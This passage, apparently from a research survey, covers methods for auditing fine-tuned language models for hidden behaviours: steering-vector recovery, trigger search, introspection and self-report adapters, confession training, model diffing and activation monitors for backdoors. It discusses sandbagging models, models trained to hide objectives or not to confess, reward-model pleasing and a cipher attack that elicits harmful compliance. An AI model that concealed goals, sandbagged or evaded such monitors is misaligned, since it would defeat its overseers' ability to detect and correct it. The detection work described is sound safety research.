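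Even the 22 successes would be hard for an auditor to use. One prompt, from a Llama teacher steered towards pandas, repeated that pandas are cute, which is close to the actual trait. Another, from an OLMo teacher steered towards dogs, asked whether all dogs should be spayed or neutered. A third, also for dogs, asked for a sentence containing "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play". All three counted as successes because they mentioned the right animal, but an auditor couldn't tell from the third whether the trait involved dogs or cats, or whether it was a preference at all.

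A prompt can therefore sometimes name what a steering vector is about. Hu and colleagues checked only whether these prompts mentioned the animal, not whether they made the original model prefer it, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt can reproduce the vector's effect.

### Recovering the vector itself

Morgulis and Hewitt searched the same kind of data for a vector instead of a prompt. They first trained steering vectors to make a model say a particular phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans". Each steered model then wrote lists of random three-digit numbers. Finally, with the original model's weights frozen, they trained a new vector so that the model would predict the lists as well as possible. They also had to find the strength of the steering and the layers where it applied during this training.

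To put the new vector into words, they added it to the original model at many strengths and asked the model short, neutral questions such as "What is this?" GPT-4o read all the answers and guessed what the vector represented. Another language model scored the guess from 0 to 3, where a score above 2 generally meant the guess was good enough to identify the phrase.

The table shows results for eight phrases, averaged over four runs. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the original. It was close to zero when the researchers ran the same search on unsteered data.

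| Meaning of the phrase | Similarity, Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity, DeepSeek-7B | Score of the guess, DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is superior to humans | 0.97 | 0.91 | 3.00 |
| Self-harm is an acceptable way to cope | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.25 |
| The government secretly controls everything | 0.81 | 0.63 | 3.00 |
| Never trust experts or authority | 0.63 | 0.77 | 3.00 |
| I hate immigrants | 0.61 | 0.73 | 3.00 |
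| You should rob a store | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.00 |
| Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple | 0.42 | 0.82 | 3.00 |
| Everything is hopeless and the world will end | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.50 |

These are impressive results from lists of numbers that look random. Students fine-tuned on the same lists still gave the phrases a fairly low probability, so the vector revealed a bias that an auditor might well have missed when talking to the students. But a closer match to the original vector didn't always lead to a better description. On DeepSeek, the vector for the government conspiracy was much less accurate than the one for self-harm, yet GPT-4o described it better.

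The original vectors were also unusually easy to describe, because Morgulis and Hewitt had trained them to produce a phrase. At high strength, they make the model repeat that phrase whatever it is asked. If a vector instead makes a model write insecure code, the model's answer to "What is this?" might not reveal anything about the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt acknowledge that many vectors may not correspond to a word or phrase.

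Their search also assumes that the source used one fixed vector across a continuous range of layers. In early experiments, the search failed on data from prompted teachers, the case where SALVE works best. An auditor who has suspicious data but doesn't know how its source was biased could run both searches, then compare how well the best prompt and the best vector predict examples that neither search used.

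An auditor who can see a steered model's activations and also has the original model can use a more direct method. If both models read the same text, the difference between their activations at the first steered layer is the steering vector multiplied by its strength. The auditor could then steer the original model with this difference and read its answers, or give the difference to an activation verbaliser, a model trained to turn activations into text.

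### Looking for a trigger

A fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger, even though the software adds the vector whether or not the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained one that made Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was in the prompt and safe options otherwise. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes which earlier words the model draws on when it answers, so the trigger, when present, affects the answer. When the researchers restored the original model's way of selecting those words, the trigger stopped working. An auditor could therefore describe such a vector as being about risk and miss that the behaviour depends on a trigger.

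In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use steering vectors to find triggers. They assumed that an auditor knows what the model does wrong but not when. Their methods look for a vector that makes the model misbehave on ordinary prompts, in the hope that it resembles the signal the trigger normally creates inside the model. The most successful method builds the vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder and minimises

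−log p(bad response | prompt, v) + λ·Σ|fᵢ|, with v = Df

where f and D are the features' strengths and directions. The second term keeps the number of features small enough for an auditor to read their labels.

Qin and colleagues tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to give a fixed response to a particular subject. One refused to answer questions about fruit, and all the vectors they found for it were related to fruit. Another gave its fixed response only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and both subjects appeared among the top three features.

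The third was a blind test, in which Hua trained the model and Qin knew only its response, not what triggered it. The labels of the leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and medical conditions. Qin treated these subjects as candidates, wrote prompts that combined them in different ways, and checked which prompts set off the response. The trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

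Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence, because each model always gave the same sentence, which was related to the trigger. The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for what would make it advise against eating bananas. The leading features from a simpler version of the method were about food safety and gluten, but also thunderstorms and skincare, and neither version found peanuts. In the unaltered Llama, the researchers looked for the concept of Mars behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons. A feature about Martian minerals came eighth on one list, below features about biblical characters and computer programming.

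In the banana case, the vectors from the main method made the model talk about the danger bananas pose to people with peanut allergies, even though none of the leading features had a label about peanuts. An auditor would have learned more from the steered answers than from the labels. Qin and colleagues point out that asking the model who shouldn't eat bananas would have been easier still.

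## Can a fine-tuned model be made to describe its own changes?

Some fine-tuned models can describe behaviours that appeared in their training data only as examples. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options, write insecure code, or steer a conversation until the other person said a particular word, and the models could sometimes describe what they had learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that stated, "The code I write is insecure."

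An auditor might therefore find a hidden behaviour by asking the model about it, but models often answer such questions wrongly, and some have been trained not to confess. Researchers have tried to get around this with self-report adapters, LoRA adapters trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. These adapters have exposed behaviours that direct questions miss, but they also make models confidently report behaviours they don't have.

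### Asking without an adapter

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated Betley's three experiments on open models. The models described themselves correctly in every answer about risk, 82% of those about code and roughly 70% of those about the word game. Fine-tuning a single layer with a rank-1 adapter or adding one steering vector gave similar results.

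The questions made this much easier than an audit. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which an auditor would ask only after suspecting something about risk. A one-word answer also requires little self-knowledge. The vector that Wang and colleagues extracted from their cautious model made words such as "cautious" more likely, which alone might produce the right answer. Bozoukov and colleagues found no sign of a general ability to self-report. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost perpendicular, and a vector from one task seldom produced correct answers about the other.

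Self-descriptions can also change when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself, and also more harmful than versions given corrective training did. An auditor could treat a high rating as a warning, but would still have to identify the harm.

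### Training models to describe themselves

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It uses many altered models whose changes the researchers already know:

1. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 altered versions of a small model, each with its own favourite topic, such as American professional basketball. A version brings up its topic only if the user's message starts with a code whose first three digits are right.
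2. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these models. They added it to each model in turn, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted the adapter to make the correct topic more likely.
3. They added the finished adapter to the other 100 models and asked the same question, without the code.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Asked the same question, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A separate model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 varied questions averaged 1.38, and did about as well as the adapter only when every question included the code. The adapter also worked on models whose trigger was an invisible character, although none of its training models had such a trigger.

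A second adapter learned to report the news headline behind a model's fine-tuning. It was trained on 8,760 models, each of which had learned 100 invented stories based on one headline, and it recovered the headlines of new models with an average score of 4.22. But each adapter worked only on its own kind of change. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, barely better than no adapter.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test models for each of the five original models they tried. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" for one password but stores that password only in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but can't easily work out what to type. They call this explanation partly speculative. If it is right, an adapter might report that the Contextual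 Optimism model gives uncritical praise, but not that only Anthropic researchers receive it.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to many more kinds of behaviour. The table shows the 682 models they used for training.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
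| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviours | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
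| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-conscious medical expert |

For most categories, the training examples came from a model whose system prompt described the behaviour, as in context distillation. Shenoy and colleagues tried to stop the adapter from relying on accidental clues in this data. For example, they removed explicit mentions of the simple rules and trained the backdoor models on normal answers to other models' triggers. In the rare-quirk data, only 6–15% of the answers showed the quirk.

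They then trained one adapter, R, on all the models together by minimising

L(R) = average of −log p(y | x; W₀ + Δᵢ + R)

W₀ stands for the original weights and Δᵢ for the change that gave model i its behaviour. x is a question, such as whether the model has any odd habits that only some prompts bring out, and y is a correct first-person description. Training changes only R, which is the same for every model, so the adapter can't just store one answer to each question. The tidal-pool model and the fire-risk model can give different correct answers to the same question only because their Δᵢ differ.

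Shenoy and colleagues added a further training stage meant to reduce invented reports. They set aside 10% of the behaviours for it, had the adapter describe the models with those behaviours, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to train the adapter on pairs of descriptions in which the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Other pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

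This stage made the reports more accurate, but it didn't teach models to say that they had nothing to report. Every training model had something to describe, and a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" scored only 3 or 4, too low ever to be the better answer in a pair. This may help to explain the adapters' most serious weakness, which is that they tended to report the training behaviours even on models that had none of them, especially the original Llama.

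### What the adapters found

An investigator agent succeeded in 59% of its AuditBench runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapters on models designed by other researchers and on models they had made themselves using a published attack.

Nine of these models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, through the attack that Halawi and colleagues described. Claude condensed each model's self-reports into five guesses, and Shenoy and colleagues repeated this five times. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of the repeats, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models. The correct guesses were that the model complied with harmful requests, and none included the cipher.

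Five guesses also leave an auditor with a lot to check. In one successful case, the correct guess was that the model followed instructions without questioning whether they were ethical. Another guess was that it refused harmful requests inconsistently. The top guess was that it played down medical emergencies, a false claim that this adapter often produces.

When asked 100 questions, the replica of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never stated its central aim of getting high scores from reward models, which Anthropic's teams had to identify to succeed. The adapter had been trained to describe single behaviours, not to state the reason behind many of them.

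The results were hardest to interpret for Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models from the AI Security Institute's game. With an adapter whose training included sandbagging, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models, which weren't sandbagging. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. A typical claim was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which closely resembles the adapter's training examples but describes neither model. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned Llama for comparison, and they acknowledge that Cedar and Oak may share some unrelated feature with the training examples.

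Larger models gave better reports. On new behaviours of the same kinds as in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. The scoring was generous, because the judge accepted reports that named only the right type of behaviour. For example, it accepted "I have issues with response length" for a model that writes overly long answers.

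Adding categories to the training set helped mostly with behaviours similar to those already in it. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on these rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven, while accuracy on AuditBench models rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

An auditor may not have an original model that is free of the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench models, one of which had Contextual Optimism. They made all the adapter's training models from the AuditBench model being tested, and never trained the adapter to report that model's AuditBench behaviour. With the adapter, the two models still reported their behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with zero without an adapter. The rates were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training.

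### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an introspection adapter on seven altered versions of Qwen3-14B in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). They asked each model 100 questions about itself and sampled five answers to each question. The hit rate is the share of questions where at least one of the five answers named the behaviour.

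| Training examples | Behaviour to report | Hit rate of the introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a rare marker, answered in French | Switches to French | 0.00 |
| Prompts containing some French, answered in English with French phrases | Inserts French phrases | 1.00 |
| Prompts with a personal aside in brackets, answered as a computer terminal session | Writes terminal sessions | 1.00 |
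| Word-counting tasks, answered as requests for cooperation | Asks for cooperation | Near 0 |
| Trivia questions with wrong answers | Gives false answers | 0.08 |
| Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient | Gives harmful advice | 0.37 |
| Numbers matched with former German cities | Brings up German nationalism or Nazi-era history | 0.33 |

The adapter described one French behaviour perfectly but was useless on the other. For the models that switched to French or asked for cooperation, at least 99% of its answers confidently described a different behaviour. An auditor who believed them would have spent time investigating behaviours the models didn't have.

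The way a model was fine-tuned could matter as much as what it learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the model that inserts French phrases, using a higher LoRA rank and scaling on fewer layers, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Adding the missing layers back didn't help. Developers can choose settings that suit the adapter when they fine-tune their own models, but auditors can't choose the settings for someone else's model.

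Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model under audit. They suspect that a model's activations can represent its learned behaviour, but that a question about itself mostly triggers the stock reply that it is helpful and harmless. SAR therefore finds a direction associated with the behaviour and keeps it active while the model describes itself. The direction is

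v = average of h(training prompts) − average of h(neutral prompts)

where h is an activation in the fine-tuned model just before it starts its answer. The adapter's training then minimises

L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10·L_describe

L_behaviour = average of ReLU(0.2 − cos(h, v))

L_describe = average of ReLU(τ − cos(h, s))

In these terms, h is an activation while the model writes about itself, and cos is cosine similarity. L_behaviour pushes the activations towards v until the similarity reaches 0.2. On its own, it could make the model answer in French instead of saying that it switches to French. L_describe counteracts this by penalising activations whose similarity to another direction, s, falls below a threshold, τ. This direction separates describing a behaviour from doing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński computed s from 168 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer mentions a feature, such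 as a language or format, in plain English, and the other uses it. L_text is an ordinary training loss on generic self-descriptions, which keeps the model from refusing or drifting out of English. The reports collapsed if any of the three terms was missing.

SAR had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and found every behaviour at least some of the time. These averages include a control model with no hidden behaviour, trained on ordinary human-written answers. The hit rate would be 0.67 even if only one answer in five were correct, assuming the answers were independent. SAR invented behaviours in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. The difference was smaller when people checked the judge's labels, with the introspection adapter inventing behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR.

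The comparison isn't quite equal, because SAR needs the model's training data and introspection adapters don't. An auditor with that data could see the French answers without any adapter. SAR is more useful if it reveals something that isn't obvious from the data. The model trained on wrong trivia answers also gave false answers to other kinds of questions. SAR described a general tendency of this sort in 420 of its 500 reports, and the introspection adapter in none. But human raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the judge classed as general. The introspection adapter did better on the model trained on German cities, with 37 general reports to SAR's 13.

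Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether SAR merely repeats the training data. They saved five versions of a French-switching model during training and trained a SAR adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 0.08 for the versions that hadn't yet learned the behaviour well, and above 0.50 for those that had. All five used the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. This gives SAR an advantage over SALVE, whose recovered prompts describe what the data could teach even if the model hasn't learned it.

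Neither kind of adapter reliably reported triggers. Some answers correctly described the model's switch to French but gave a made-up trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

### Training models to admit mistakes

A model may also be able to describe a hidden objective but lie about it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) addresses this with self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to be honest about simple errors. Li and colleagues wrote 385 factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers.

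They then gave the model longer tasks, with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, a tutor had to get the user's email address. In another, a travel assistant had to book flights only with American Airlines, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it had hidden goals. They measured the results with the F1 score,

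F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of confessions that are true and R is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model confesses. The F1 score averaged 0.98 after the fine-tuning. It was 0 for the normal GPT-4.1, which never confessed. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the normal model. In three of the four tasks, giving the model a harmless cover story made little difference.

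When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and not on the false answers, it confessed much less and revealed no details. They also trained GPT-4.1 on hard questions it consistently got wrong. Training it to admit errors it didn't believe it had made had little effect on its later honesty. Its honesty improved much more when they trained it to answer according to its own mistaken beliefs.

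These results show that a model can become more willing to disclose an objective it can read in its system prompt. They don't show that it can describe a behaviour stored in its weights, and Li and colleagues warn that the method may not carry over to such behaviours. The model may also have confessed partly because it had become less obedient, since confessing meant breaking an instruction. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the fine-tuned model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%.

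### Reading the change or guessing

When models with different fine-tuning answer identical questions with different correct reports, the difference must come from their fine-tuning. The adapter might still extract very little information from that fine-tuning. It could detect that something about a model resembles the sandbagging examples, then fill in the details from those examples. This would explain the password that kept appearing in Cedar and Oak's reports.

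How often an adapter reports a behaviour also depends on the models used to train it. When Shenoy and colleagues included the benign roles in training, reports of harmful AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average, even though the audited models were the same. They suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm.

Evidence also suggests that, even before an adapter is added, fine-tuned models contain the information needed to describe their changes. Shenoy and colleagues used the logit lens on a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. When the model was asked about itself, words related to the warnings appeared in its middle layers but faded before the final ones, so they didn't reach the answer. With the adapter, they persisted to the end. On Qwen3-14B, even a single added vector more than doubled the rate of correct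 reports, which suggests that the adapter mostly brings out information that is already there.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and the model represents something about those states, not just is affected by them. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, and the models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the labels no longer matched anything meaningful in the text.

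An auditor can meet the first condition by asking every model exactly the same questions. Some questions in Shenoy and colleagues' training set, however, asked about harmful tendencies or described a particular task, which gives away part of the answer. The second condition matters less for an audit, since an accurate report is useful even if the model has no concept of its own states.

A generic description can also seem accurate because models behave alike. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that different models agree with many of the same statements, so predicting how a typical model would respond can look like self-knowledge. The paper therefore examines how a model's behaviour differs from the typical model's. An auditor could similarly run an adapter on the original model and several harmless fine-tuned ones, and discount any report that recurs across these models.

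In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to make models report whether fine-tuning had made them safer or riskier. They compared these adapters with ordinary classifiers trained on the same models' activations. On kinds of risk that were new to both, the classifiers scored 54.1 on average and standard adapters scored 49.4. On new models with familiar risks, the adapters did better, scoring 51.9 against 48.5. A correct report therefore doesn't show that a model has special access to its own states, because a much simpler tool can often extract the same information.

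The other control swapped activations between paired models, one safer and one riskier, when both had reported their change correctly. Replacing the fine-tuning's direct contribution in one model with the other's had weak and inconsistent effects on the answer. The effects were stronger with the Delta-Aware adapter, which processes that contribution separately. The weak effects don't mean the standard adapter was guessing, since the two models received identical questions and differed only in their fine-tuning. The information may have reached the answer indirectly, through changes that earlier layers passed on.

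In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) invented 100 characters, each with five random preferences about a kind of product, such as the noise and price of washing machines. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose between products on each character's behalf, then asked it in separate conversations how much each feature mattered. The training data contained only choices, and because the preferences were random (a character might prefer noisy washing machines), the model could not infer them from common sense.

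After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to act on the preferences long before it could report them, so a model's failure to mention a behaviour is poor evidence that the behaviour is absent. Smaller models trained on all their layers never learned to report the preferences accurately. A 14-billion-weight model did much better when training changed only its first 10 to 20 layers, perhaps because the preferences have to be stored early enough for later layers to report them.

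Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside the model for a sign that a report is based on the learned preference. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small adapters that made good choices, one on top of the version that reported accurately and one on top of the version that didn't. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for adapters on the accurate version and 0.08 for adapters on the other. A high score suggests that a report and a choice have the same cause. However, individual scores overlapped between the two groups, and a low score doesn't show that a particular report is false.

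## What does a comparison with the original model reveal?

An auditor who has the original model can look for changes without asking the fine-tuned model about itself. A person can't interpret the raw difference between the two models' weights, so model diffing methods look for a part of the change that is interpretable. These methods compare the models' activations, next-token scores, weights or finished answers.

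The auditor usually doesn't know what triggers the hidden behaviour, so many of these methods run both models on ordinary text unrelated to it. This works surprisingly well on many model organisms, because narrow training often affects a model even on unrelated subjects.

### Activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and computes

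δⱼ = average of [h_tuned,ⱼ(x) − h_original,ⱼ(x)]

where x is a text and h is the activation at its jth token, in the model's middle layer. The method does this for each of the first five tokens. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what fine-tuning changed in all of them.

To put δ into words, the researchers used an existing technique called Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a placeholder. They then replaced the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of δ. If the model continues the pattern, it should repeat the word the new activation represents. For the Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The most likely token by far was another arrow, so an auditor has to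 look further down the list.

The second way to read δ is to steer with it. The researchers added α·δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests, setting α as high as they could without making the text incoherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model's reply included "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

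Minder and colleagues gave these results to investigator agents based on GPT-5, which tried to describe what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Some agents could also send prompts to both the fine-tuned and the original model. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
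|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly helped, but a grade of 2 was easy to reach. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, and an agent could score 2 on these by naming the subject, without knowing that any of the facts were false. One group had learned bad advice about baking cakes, such as always setting the oven to 450 degrees, and the agent only had to mention cake baking.

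An auditor may not need the exact model that the developer fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the base model from before chat training. The difference then included everything learned in chat training, but the agent did about as well.

The researchers suspect that the signal comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by developing a slight, constant bias towards baking. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values only along the direction of δ. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three models tested, so the bias had been making their predictions worse.

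Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the signal. Adding one ordinary text for every ten invented documents reduced it substantially, and the agents' average grade never exceeded 2 when there were equal numbers of each. Some of the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. ADL's success on narrowly trained models may therefore not carry over to commercial ones.

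### Scores for the next token

A model may become slightly more likely to use a word without ever using it in the answers an auditor reads. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities:

P(v) = e^ℓ(v) / Σ e^ℓ(w)

Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Diff Mining has three steps:

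1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the program subtracts the original model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's logit.
2. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
3. It counts how often each token appears on these lists and ranks the tokens by that count.

The table shows an invented example with three texts, four tokens and lists of only two tokens each.

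| Text so far | Rise for "chocolate" | Rise for "platform" | Rise for "door" | Rise for "budget" | The two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train left the | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | platform, chocolate |
| She slowly opened the | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | door, chocolate |
| Ministers rejected the | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | budget, chocolate |

"Chocolate" ranks first because it appears on all three lists, though it never has the largest rise. A rise of 0.8 roughly doubles a token's probability. If "chocolate" had a one-in-a-million chance of following "The train left the", it would now have about two in a million, a change that an auditor who sampled answers would never notice.

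Kocher and colleagues tried the method on the replica of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements, and together they related to at least a third of the model's 52 biases. "AI" came first, on about 60% of the lists. The top tokens also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias towards mentioning colours in Spanish answers, and maths problems produced "odds", which matched a bias towards writing probabilities as odds.

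That is about as many biases as the introspection adapter revealed on the same model, but the adapter described behaviours, whereas Diff Mining produces only keywords. Kocher and colleagues matched the keywords to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would see "aluminum", "sodium" and "atomic" and still have to work out that the model adds atomic numbers to its answers. But the keywords suggest topics to ask about, and a few questions about metals might expose the behaviour.

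Diff Mining also worked better than ADL when the training data included ordinary text. On versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false baking facts, it found more relevant tokens and led to better descriptions at every proportion tested, up to two ordinary texts for each invented document. But the comparison covered only one small model, and it used the logit lens to read ADL's activation differences, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more effective.

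If a model has learned several things, their keywords appear together in one list. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, this produced one group of baking words and another of coding words. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented training documents. An auditor could easily mistake these fragments for part of the hidden behaviour.

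Another option is to exaggerate the difference while the model writes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls its version adversarial decoding. In its simplest form, the idea is to replace each logit with

ℓ′ = ℓ_tuned + α(ℓ_tuned − ℓ_reference)

Suppose the model has only two possible next words, "brilliant" and "flawed". The original model gives them logits of 2 and 5, and the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 5. Fine-tuning has raised the probability of "brilliant" from 5% to 12%. With α = 3, the logit of "brilliant" becomes 6 and its probability 73%, so the auditor would probably see it in the first answer. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, as with steering.

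On AuditBench, adversarial decoding did about as well as the weight-based method from the same study. It also worked without the original model, using a reference with a prompt about safety instead. Adversarial decoding requires access to logits but not to weights.

### The strongest part of the weight change

The weight-based method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* is called SVD rank truncation. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix, including the change in a model's weights, as a sum of simple parts:

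ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, v, by adding one direction, u, to its output. The singular value, σ, is the strength of the response, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. A LoRA adapter of rank 64 has at most 64 parts in each matrix. SVD rank truncation keeps only the first:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

If a change had three parts with strengths 8, 2 and 1, the first would account for 64/69, or 93%, of its squared size. The auditor applies only the first part to the original model and questions the resulting model.

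On AuditBench, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a substantial improvement over earlier methods for models trained on documents, but almost none for models trained on conversations. This would make sense if the strongest part contained the planted behaviour and the weaker parts contained the later training not to confess. Removing the weaker parts would then return the model to roughly its state before that training. Even before that training, the conversation-trained models admitted their behaviour far less often than the document-trained ones, so the method had fewer confessions to restore.

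AuditBench may also suit the method because each model has only one planted behaviour. A single direction is less likely to capture 52 biases in one model, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance how many parts to keep.

### Watching for unusual inputs

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the same decomposition to monitor a model while it runs. From each layer, they take the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's activations, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of the change fine-tuning made to each matrix. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between these directions and the activations, and records the highest and lowest value for each direction. If any token in a new conversation produces a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range.

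Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of conversations with a trigger. The monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

For the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Two of that model's trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably learned to treat their effects as normal. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. The Contextual Optimism model could cause the same problem, since ordinary users sometimes mention Anthropic.

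The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor sees more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new record on any of t directions is at most about

2t/n

This is because each direction has a highest and a lowest value, and each of the n conversations is equally likely to have produced either one. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The true rate should fall faster, because one unusual conversation often sets records on several directions at once.

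The monitor can't find a backdoor if nobody uses the trigger, so it is more useful to a company that runs a model than to an auditor who examines it before release. However, Zhong and Raghunathan adapted it for auditing. They ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions were about emojis, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

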